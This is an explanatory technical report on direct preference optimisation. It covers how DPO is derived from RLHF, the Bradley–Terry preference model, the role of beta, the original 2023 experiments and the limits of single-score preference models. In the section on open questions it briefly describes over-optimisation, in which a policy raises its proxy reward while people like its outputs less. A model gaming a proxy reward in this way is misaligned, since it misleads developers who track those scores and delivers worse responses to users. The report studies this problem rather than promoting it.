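# Direct Preference Optimisation: How Language Models Learn Behaviour from Preference Data, What the Method Assumes, and How Robust the Results Are

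## Background: training a language model on comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) changes how a language model responds by training it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response marked as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a separate network to score responses and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO leaves out the scoring network and fits the language model to the pairs with a single classification loss. Developers adopted it largely because it is much easier to run. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models that used DPO or a variant of it.

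DPO takes its objective and its model of human judgment from RLHF. Understanding either method requires knowing what it means for a language model to give one response a higher probability than another.

### The probability of a response

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A sampling procedure picks one token, and the step repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

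π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the response's tokens. The policy π is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions.

Suppose a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. Its total probability is their product, 0.09. For a 200-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.5, the product is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which is inconveniently small. Training code therefore uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For the three-token response, the sum is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41, the natural logarithm of 0.09.

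Every extra token adds a zero or negative term to a response's log probability, so long responses tend to have low total probability however good they are. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, point out that this matters for preference data, where people usually prefer the longer response. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so training that makes one response more likely must make others less likely. This constraint does not determine which ones.

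### Why comparisons

The most direct way to change a policy is to train it on examples. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes prompts paired with good responses and adjusts the model's weights to raise the log-probability of each response. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes three problems with SFT. The loss treats an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym as the same sort of error. It also rewards the model for imitating the weak examples in the data along with the strong ones. Finally, when the model generates text, it has to continue from its own earlier tokens, which may be unlike anything in the examples.

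Someone also has to produce the examples. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, began with tasks that people cannot demonstrate. No one can perform a backflip by controlling a simulated robot's joints, but almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. The researchers showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical query, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach the backflip. In some domains, people also found comparing clips easier than giving an absolute score.

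Similarly, choosing the better of two summaries is less work than writing an excellent one. But a single comparison carries at most one bit of information, whereas a written example specifies every token. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labellers' time for their comparisons, and the expense kept them from collecting an equal quantity of high-quality written examples to test against. Their results show that comparisons work well, but not whether spending the same money on better examples would have worked as well.

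Each resulting data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing").

### From comparisons to scores

A pair records which response won but not by how much. To get from many such verdicts to a number for each response, RLHF relies on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a score r(x, y), and that the probability of a person preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores:

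P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. As with Elo, only the difference matters, and DPO's derivation depends on this property. Scores of 101 and 100, for example, give the same prediction as scores of 1 and 0.

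Christiano and colleagues modified the formula to allow a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the better option is obvious. Most later work uses the formula without this allowance, although human preferences can change over time, depend on framing or be circular, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes.

### The three steps of RLHF

Christiano and colleagues had worked with robots and Atari games, and Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general requests. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT, and the three-step pipeline used to train them became standard.

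Training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors supplied example responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on responses to about 13,000 prompts. One copy of the resulting model, the policy, is then trained further. Another copy stays frozen as the reference model, π_ref, and is used to measure how far the policy has moved.

Next comes the reward model. For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over the pairs:

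−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the chosen response scores 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points below, the loss is 2.13. Minimising the loss means finding the scores that make the labellers' actual choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. Ouyang and colleagues tested their reward models on labellers whose judgments were not used in training, and the models predicted 69.6% of those labellers' choices. This is not far below the rate at which labellers agreed with each other, which was 73% to 77%.

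The last step is reinforcement learning, on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The score cannot be backpropagated through the network as an SFT loss can, because picking a token is a discrete choice with no gradient. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm classically used in RLHF, instead learns from sampled responses and their scores, and it limits how much the policy can change in one update. It usually relies on another network, the value function, to estimate the expected score.

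The quantity to maximise has two parts:

average reward r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over prompts and the responses that the policy generates. The second part contains the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. The coefficient β (beta) sets how heavily the objective penalises moving away from the reference model. If the policy makes a response ten times as probable as it was under the reference model, the log ratio is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.23 points of reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

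Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, that without the penalty the best policy would in theory put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response to each prompt. The penalty therefore preserves some variety. It also keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to give sensible scores. Stiennon and colleagues showed why this matters by training several policies against one reward model with different values of β and having labellers compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the labellers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their judgments.

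The penalty does not prevent every unwanted change. InstructGPT's scores fell on several public language benchmarks, and Ouyang and colleagues reduced the drops by adding some of the original pretraining objective back to training.

Still, the pipeline worked. In the summarisation study, labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for an SFT model ten times its size, though part of RLHF's advantage came from longer summaries. Labellers also preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the pipeline was complex and needed a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser took about 320 GPU-days, and this form of PPO uses a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value function. DPO keeps the comparison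 pairs, the reference model and β, but trains the policy without a separate reward model, a value function or reinforcement learning.

### Dispositions and how to measure them

Developers usually want preference training to change how a model responds to new prompts, for example by making it more careful or less flattering. In this report, a disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way across many prompts, measured by the model's behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the underlying tendencies that shape responses in social situations. The definition here makes no claim about what underlies the behaviour.

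Their procedure is still a good example of the measurement. They turned items from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 realistic requests for advice, each with two opposing courses of action, such as booking a bargain holiday at once or checking one's savings first. They drew 20 free-form answers per request from each of 25 models and had another language model sort every answer by the action it recommended. The share of impulsive recommendations, averaged over the relevant requests, measures a model's impulsiveness as an adviser. Using a wide range of requests matters more than drawing many answers to each, because a model's repeated answers mostly agreed more than 90% of the time, even on dilemmas that split human respondents evenly.

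Free generation of this kind is slow to collect and grade, so researchers often report quicker measures, such as how the model ranks existing preference pairs. Chen and colleagues define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Reward accuracy, which is common in DPO work, is the share of pairs in which the chosen response's probability has grown by a larger factor than the rejected one's, relative to the reference model. The two measures can disagree. For example, if the chosen response rises from a probability of 0.001 to 0.002 while the rejected one stays at 0.01, reward accuracy counts the pair as correct, although the policy is still five times as likely to produce the rejected response.

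Neither figure describes what the model normally writes. A policy can rank the chosen response far above the rejected one while giving almost all its probability to a third response that no labeller saw. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that only a form of win rate accounts for both what people prefer and how often the model produces it. Win rate is how often people prefer the model's responses to a competitor's. Because it measures general approval, it cannot show whether a model won by becoming more careful or more flattering, so a claim about a disposition needs a test of that disposition.

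The other easy option is to ask the model about itself. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found in *The Personality Illusion* that models answer personality questionnaires much more consistently after instruction tuning or preference training than base models do. But the answers were poor predictors of behaviour. Only about 24% of the links between a reported trait and performance on a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction human studies would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. Taubenfeld and colleagues found the same mismatch. All 25 of their models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

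The gap between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour remained when the questionnaire was designed for language models rather than humans. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used 300 new items about habits specific to these systems, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Across five traits, the average correlation between models' self-descriptions and human ratings of their free-form answers was 0.09. Wordiness had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that estimate is compatible with zero.

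A model's description of itself can in principle be informative. In *Looking Inward (2024)*, models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, and their predictions shifted when the researchers changed that behaviour. But those models had been trained on the task, unlike the models in the questionnaire studies. For a model without such training, the text it generates freely is much better evidence of its behaviour than its self-description.

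That evidence also has a weakness, because the grader is often another language model. In Contreras's data, model judges' ratings of wordiness correlated with actual word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. If preference training makes responses longer, a researcher who relies on such judges can overestimate how much people would notice the extra length.

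## How direct preference optimisation works

The last step of RLHF searches for a policy with a high average reward and a small KL divergence from the reference model. DPO avoids this search by using an exact formula for the policy that maximises this objective under any given reward function. Rearranging the formula gives a reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Rafailov and colleagues used this result to write the Bradley–Terry loss in terms of the policy instead of a reward model. The derivation takes a few lines of algebra and one standard inequality.

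### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt x, a reward function r, and a policy that can be any probability distribution over responses. With the KL divergence written out as an average over the policy's own responses, the quantity to maximise is

average of [ r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) ]

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise:

average of [ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y) / β ]

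Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms merge into one logarithm:

average of log[ π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)) ]

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. The obstacle is that the denominator's values do not generally add up to one over all responses, so they are not a probability distribution. Dividing them by their sum makes them one. That sum is the partition function:

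Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β), over all responses y

The resulting distribution is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Written in terms of π*, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The partition function Z(x) does not depend on π, so minimising this expression means minimising the KL divergence. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the unique optimal policy.

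*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this solution as the reference policy "tilted" by exponentiated reward. It multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then rescales all the results equally so that they sum to one.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and β is 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Best policy | Log ratio of best policy to reference |
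|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.36 | −0.33 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.22 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.33 |

The fourth column adds up to Z(x) = 3.78, and dividing each entry by this sum gives the best policy. Response B has the highest reward but does not get all the probability. A policy that always produced B would have a reward of 2 and a KL penalty of 1.20, leaving 0.80. The reference model has an average reward of 1.10 and no penalty. The best policy has an average reward of 1.534 and a penalty of 0.205, leaving about 1.33.

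Rafailov and colleagues credit earlier work for the formula. On its own, the formula was of little use for language models because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ different responses of 200 tokens.

### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

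r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

In the example, log Z(x) is 1.33. Adding it to B's log ratio of 0.67 gives B's reward of 2. Someone who did not know Z(x) could still recover the differences between rewards, but not the rewards themselves. B's log ratio minus A's is 0.67 − (−0.33) = 1, which equals B's reward minus A's.

Differences are all that the Bradley–Terry model uses. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

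P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ( β log(π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

The intractable sum has gone. What remains is the probabilities that two language models give to two known responses, and a computer can calculate those directly. DPO now replaces the unknown π* with a trainable policy π_θ, where θ stands for the network's weights, and looks for the weights that make the labellers' actual choices most probable. The loss for one pair is

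−log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

This is the loss used to train the reward model in RLHF, with β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) in place of the reward model's score. That expression is called the implicit reward, written r̂(x, y). DPO does fit a reward model, and the language model it trains is the best policy for that reward, a point Lambert says people often misunderstand.

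For example, suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log probability of −120 and the rejected one −100, and after some training the policy gives them −115 and −105. The chosen response has gained 5 and the rejected one has lost 5, so the margin between them has changed by 10. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, the model's predicted chance of the labeller's choice is σ(1), or 73%, and the loss is 0.31. Before training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, or 0.69. The loss has fallen even though the policy still gives the rejected response about 22,000 times the probability of the chosen one, because the loss depends only on how the two probabilities have moved relative to the reference model.

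The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses under the Plackett–Luce model, which generalises Bradley–Terry. Rafailov and colleagues derive this version, but Lambert notes that practitioners use it far less than the pairwise one.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes several other methods from the same period as DPO that also train on comparisons without reinforcement learning. SLiC-HF penalises the model whenever the chosen response's log probability does not exceed the rejected one's by a fixed margin, and adds an SFT term to keep the model's output sensible. RRHF learns from ranked lists but still needs a reward model to rank them. Neither loss contains a reference model, whereas DPO's does because it is derived from the KL-regularised objective. SLiC-HF came out before DPO, and Lambert attributes its failure to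 become widely used to a combination of luck and effectiveness.

### Why the substitution loses no reward function

Replacing a separate reward with a log ratio of probabilities might have narrowed the range of preferences that training can express. Because the policy's probabilities add up to one, the implicit rewards must make the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r̂(x, y) / β) over all responses y equal one. Ordinary rewards don't have to meet this constraint, and the rewards 1, 2 and 0 in the example break it because they give a sum of 3.78.

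Rafailov and colleagues prove that the constraint does not limit the preferences or best policies that a reward function can represent. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, meaning r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x). For example, adding 5 points to every response to one prompt and subtracting 3 from every response to another gives an equivalent reward. Equivalent rewards are interchangeable in RLHF. They predict the same preferences because f(x) cancels in every comparison, and they have the same best policy because adding f(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator, Z(x), by the same factor.

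The theorem is that every class of equivalent rewards contains a reward of the form β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) for some policy π. The proof subtracts β log Z(x) from any reward in the class. This term depends only on the prompt, so the result stays in the class, and by the inversion formula it equals β times the log ratio of the best policy to the reference. In the example, subtracting 1.33 from 1, 2 and 0 gives −0.33, 0.67 and −1.33, the last column of the table. The class contains only one such reward, because after adding any nonzero f(x) the policy's probabilities would no longer add up to one.

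The theorem has two explicit conditions. β must be positive, and the reference model must give every response a probability above zero, because a finite reward only rescales that probability and cannot raise it from zero. Language models meet the second condition because the function that produces their token probabilities never outputs an exact zero. The theorem also allows π to be any distribution, whereas a real network has limited capacity and cannot set the probability of each response independently. Finally, the theorem describes which rewards a policy can represent, but it does not establish that a finite set of noisy labels will identify the right one. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats this identification problem as the central risk for both reward models and direct losses.

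### What a training step changes

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β × σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) × [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x) ]

The optimiser moves the weights against the gradient, which cancels the minus sign at the front. The bracket then gives the direction of the update, towards a higher log probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. SFT on chosen responses would use only the first term in the bracket.

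The σ term is a weight between 0 and 1. It equals the probability, according to the current implicit rewards, that a labeller would have picked the rejected response, so it is largest when those rewards, rather than the policy's own probabilities, rank the pair in the wrong order. At the start of training, the weight is 0.5 for every pair. It is 0.88 if the rejected response's implicit reward is 2 points higher than the chosen one's, and 0.12 if it is 2 points lower. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the model has not yet fitted.

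The reference model appears in the gradient only inside this weight. Without the weight, each step would push the chosen response's log probability up and the rejected one's down equally hard, however far apart they already were. A log probability has no lower limit, so the pushing down would never end. Rafailov and colleagues tested a baseline like this, called unlikelihood training. On Reddit posts, it produced summaries that were largely the word "when" repeated dozens of times. Removing the weight also removes the reference model, so we cannot tell from this failure which of the two matters more.

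β multiplies the whole step, and so affects the speed of learning as well as its destination.

DPO applies the same weight to every token in a response. If a rejected answer contains five correct lines of arithmetic and one mistake, DPO pushes down the probability of all six lines. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) reduced the penalty on tokens in the rejected response whose gradients pointed in the same direction as the chosen response's. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 41.0 to 42.0 at the usual β, and the gain was much larger when β was low.

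The gradient controls only the gap between the log probabilities of the two responses. If the log probability of the chosen response falls by 5 and that of the rejected response falls by 15, the gap still widens by 10. In practice, the probability of chosen responses often does fall.

### The algorithm

In the original recipe, the SFT model generates two responses to each prompt and people choose between them. Most users instead take an existing dataset. If the SFT model that wrote its responses is available, it serves as the reference model. If not, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use that, so that the reference is at least familiar with the kind of text in the data. Training then runs as follows:

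```
policy    = copy of the reference model
reference = frozen

for each batch of pairs (prompt x, chosen w, rejected l):
    chosen_change   = log policy(w | x) - log reference(w | x)
    rejected_change = log policy(l | x) - log reference(l | x)
    loss = average of -log(sigmoid(beta * (chosen_change - rejected_change)))
    update the policy's weights to reduce the loss
```

Each response's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, excluding the prompt's. The training loop generates no text. The reference model's log probabilities never change, so one can compute them once and store them. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory use.

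Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for most tasks and 0.5 for summaries, with 64 pairs per batch and a learning rate of one millionth. The code was easy to copy, but Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course that after the paper appeared in May 2023, people took until about the autumn to work out which data and settings made DPO perform well, including the surprisingly low learning rates it needed.

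### What beta does

In the exact solution, a smaller β lets rewards move the policy further from the reference model. With β at 1, the three-response example gave probabilities of 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. Raising β to 5 gives 0.49, 0.36 and 0.16, which is close to the reference. Lowering it to 0.5 gives 0.18, 0.81 and 0.01, and at 0.1 response B has more than 99.99% of the probability.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the relationship in a convenient form:

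log(π*(y_w | x) / π*(y_l | x)) = log(π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) + (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) / β

The reward gap, divided by β, is added to the reference model's existing preference. If the reference model favours the lower-reward response and β is large enough, the optimal policy favours it too. At β = 5 in the example, A remains more likely than B despite its lower reward. This is also the correct optimum of the RLHF objective, so solving that objective perfectly need not produce a model that usually gives the preferred response.

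The formula also shows how far the model must move from the reference model at a given β. For the model to predict that labellers choose one response over another 73% of the time, the two implicit rewards must differ by 1. At β = 0.1, the log ratios must then differ by 10, a factor of about 22,000 in relative probability. Spread over a 200-token response, this is a small change per token, making each one about 5% more likely.

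In actual training, a smaller β does not always produce a policy further from the reference model, although the preceding argument implies that it should, because β also multiplies the gradient. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model at several values of β with the same learning rate, using plain gradient descent. The size of the first gradient was proportional to β, to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. The KL divergence at the end of training was 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at still smaller values the updates were so weak that the policy hardly moved from its starting point.

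This makes the loss a poor guide for choosing β. Two of Kruzhilov's runs had nearly identical validation losses, although one used twice the β and half the learning rate of the other. Their KL divergences from the reference model differed by a factor of about 3, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of responses to general instructions, differed by about 14 percentage points. Dividing the loss by β allows the two effects to be adjusted separately without changing the optimum.

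Dutulescu and colleagues got quite different results at small β. They fully fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on about 209,000 pairs with seven values of β between 0.2 and 0.002. Average benchmark performance peaked near 0.02 and fell sharply below that, and at 0.002 the model had lost almost all its ability. Their optimiser, AdamW, probably explains much of the difference. It rescales each update by the typical size of recent gradients, which largely cancels β's effect on step size, as Kruzhilov also observes, but not its effect on how far the policy can move. With their modified loss, which avoids lowering the probability of useful tokens in rejected responses, performance kept improving as β fell to 0.002. Much of the damage at low β therefore seems to come from making those tokens less likely.

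The best value of β also depends on the data. When the labels contain little information, a higher β helps by limiting how far the policy follows them. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), a model judged its own answers to make the pairs, so many labels were close to arbitrary. With the usual β of 0.1, the trained model solved 5.06% of problems in one attempt. The best DPO configuration, with a β of 5, reached 13.56%, though ordinary SFT did better still.

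### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models that are small and old by current standards.

The film-review experiment is the closest test of the derivation, because the true reward was known. GPT-2-large received the first 2 to 8 tokens of an IMDb review and had to continue it with positive sentiment. The researchers generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, giving six pairs per opening, and used an existing sentiment classifier to label the more positive continuation in each pair. They then did 22 training runs, varying the method and how strongly it discouraged departures from the reference model. Every 100 steps, they measured the classifier's average score and the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO with direct access to the classifier.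 DPO and PPO optimise the same objective, so this is evidence that DPO optimised it better in this setting. But the outputs were simple, and the labels lacked the inconsistency of human judgements.

For summaries, the researchers started from an SFT version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and used the Reddit posts and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They barely tuned β. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of 0, DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's won 57%, its best result. Temperature controls how random the generated text is, and at high temperatures PPO's results fell to the level of the base model, while DPO's fell much less. Further SFT on the chosen summaries brought no significant improvement, so the gain came from the contrast between good and bad summaries.

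The dialogue experiment used 170,000 conversations from a public Anthropic dataset and Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. No SFT model existed for this data, so the researchers made a reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses GPT-4 rated above the chosen ones in the dataset. It did about as well as generating 128 responses and keeping the one a reward model scored highest, which is far too slow for normal use. The experiment provides little evidence about PPO because the one PPO-trained model the researchers could find did no better than the base model. They used the best-of-128 method as a rough stand-in.

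The paper's appendix includes some of GPT-4's mistakes as a judge. In one example, the DPO model was asked for 7 plus 2, answered nine, and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 chose the dataset's preferred answer, 11, as the accurate one.

Rafailov and colleagues tested the summarisers on a different kind of text, news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, without further training. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, and PPO's 26%. DPO did better even though PPO's training had also used extra unlabelled Reddit posts. Both win rates were far below those on Reddit, and this was a mild test of generalisation because the task was still summarisation.

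Twenty-five volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, also compared summaries of Reddit posts. They preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgments. Sampling error alone is about six percentage points either way, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain. Two people judging the same pair agreed only 65% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often, 67% of the time, but its choices depended on the prompt. It chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when the prompt asked for conciseness and 47% of the time with a simpler prompt that did not, which would have made PPO the winner. The main summarisation results use the first prompt, which came closer to the human judgments.

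### The questions the authors left open

The largest model in these experiments had 6 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues did not know whether DPO would work on much larger ones. It has since worked on much larger models, and Lambert lists Nemotron 4 340B among those that used DPO or a variant. More recent open models, such as Olmo 3 from November 2025, also used it. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and later comparisons have mostly favoured PPO, a reinforcement learning method, by a small margin.

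*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared how DPO's implicit reward and an explicit reward model generalise, training both on the same data, with the same loss and the same six starting models. When the test responses were paraphrased or translated, the implicit rewards usually ranked them less accurately than the explicit ones. The implicit reward depends on the probability of specific tokens, so raising it for one response can leave the reward for a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. An explicit reward model uses the model's internal representation of the whole response, which is similar for both wordings. On new subjects (mathematics and code), the implicit rewards did as well or better. These results concern ranking existing responses, and a model can rank responses well without being able to write good ones. In one experiment,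 a model learned to recognise routes that visit every point of a network exactly once and return to the start. Its implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time on new examples, but the model could not generate a single valid route.

The original DPO paper reported a slight drop in dialogue win rate late in training and raised the possibility that this was over-optimisation, the problem in RLHF where the reward model's score keeps rising while people like the responses less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied the question using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. It found that the problem persisted without a separate reward model. As the policy moved away from the reference model, its win rate on Reddit summaries rose and then fell. With a small β, most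 runs of the largest model peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. For DPO, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had much relationship to the win rate, so a developer who tracked only those two numbers would not see that the summaries were getting worse.

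## The assumption that one score explains every comparison

DPO keeps RLHF's Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that one score per response explains every comparison. The scores must explain the strength of preferences as well as their order, and real preferences need not fit this assumption. Going back to RLHF does not help in theory, because Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy whether or not people follow the model, provided that some finite reward function fits their preferences best.

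### What the model demands of probabilities

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score. If a share p of people choose one response over another, the difference between their scores is the log-odds of that preference, log(p / (1 − p)). A share of 73% corresponds to a difference of about 1 point. If 73% of people choose A over B and 73% choose B over C, A scores about 2 points higher than C, and the model requires that about 88% choose A over C.

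Suppose people actually choose A over C only 73% of the time. Their preferences still give a consistent order of A, B, C, but no set of scores reproduces all three percentages. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores predict 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C and 80% for A over C. Each prediction favours the response that most people choose but gets the percentage wrong.

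The answer also depends on which pairs are in the data. If the data contain only A–B and B–C comparisons, the scores fit them perfectly and predict 88% for A–C, which nobody compared. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a fitted reward model depends on the distribution of responses in its training data. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly true, a different mix of pairs would change only the precision of the scores.

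If preferences form a true cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 73% of the time, the best-fitting scores are all equal. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, and DPO's ideal policy keeps the three responses in the same proportions as the reference model. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) shows one way such a cycle could arise. Its experiments use UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt, each rated on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Comparing each pair on a different quality produces a cycle, even though the ratings on any one quality are consistent. Disagreement between groups of raters can also produce a cycle.

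### Triangle-curl

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences are from any set of scores. Let f(y, y′) be the log-odds that people prefer y to y′. For three responses to the same prompt, the curl is

f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁)

The consistent ordering with three 73% preferences has a curl of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the cycle has a curl of 3. The triangle-curl, written I, is the average squared curl over prompts and over three responses drawn independently from the same distribution.

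The triangle-curl is zero for every triangle exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. If the model holds, the score differences around any triangle cancel: (s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + (s₃ − s₁) = 0. Conversely, if every curl is zero, we can choose any response y₀ and give each response y the score s(y) = f(y, y₀), its log-odds against y₀. Zero curl around y, y′ and y₀ then means that f(y, y′) = s(y) − s(y′), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

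A positive curl raises the lowest loss that DPO can reach. Wills and colleagues compare this loss with that of an unrestricted predictor, which can give every pair its own probability. The difference is the excess loss, and for the best scores in a given class it is at most

(1/8) × (the class's smallest mean squared error in matching the ideal score differences) + I/24

The ideal score of a response is its average log-odds of being preferred to a randomly drawn competitor. These scores still leave a mean squared error of I/3 in the log-odds. An error of e in the log-odds adds at most e²/8 to the loss, so the curl adds at most I/24 to the average loss.

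A lower bound of δ²I/6 also holds if every true preference probability, and every probability that the model can predict, lies between δ and 1 − δ. The bounds can be far apart. When δ is 0.1, the lower bound is I/600, 25 times smaller than I/24. Ordinary implicit rewards don't keep the predicted probabilities within this range, so Wills and colleagues apply the lower bound to networks with clipped scores.

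In the examples, a mild violation has a small effect. When each pair is equally common, the unrestricted predictor has a loss of 0.582. Using the best scores instead raises the loss by 0.011 for the consistent ordering and by 0.111 for the cycle.

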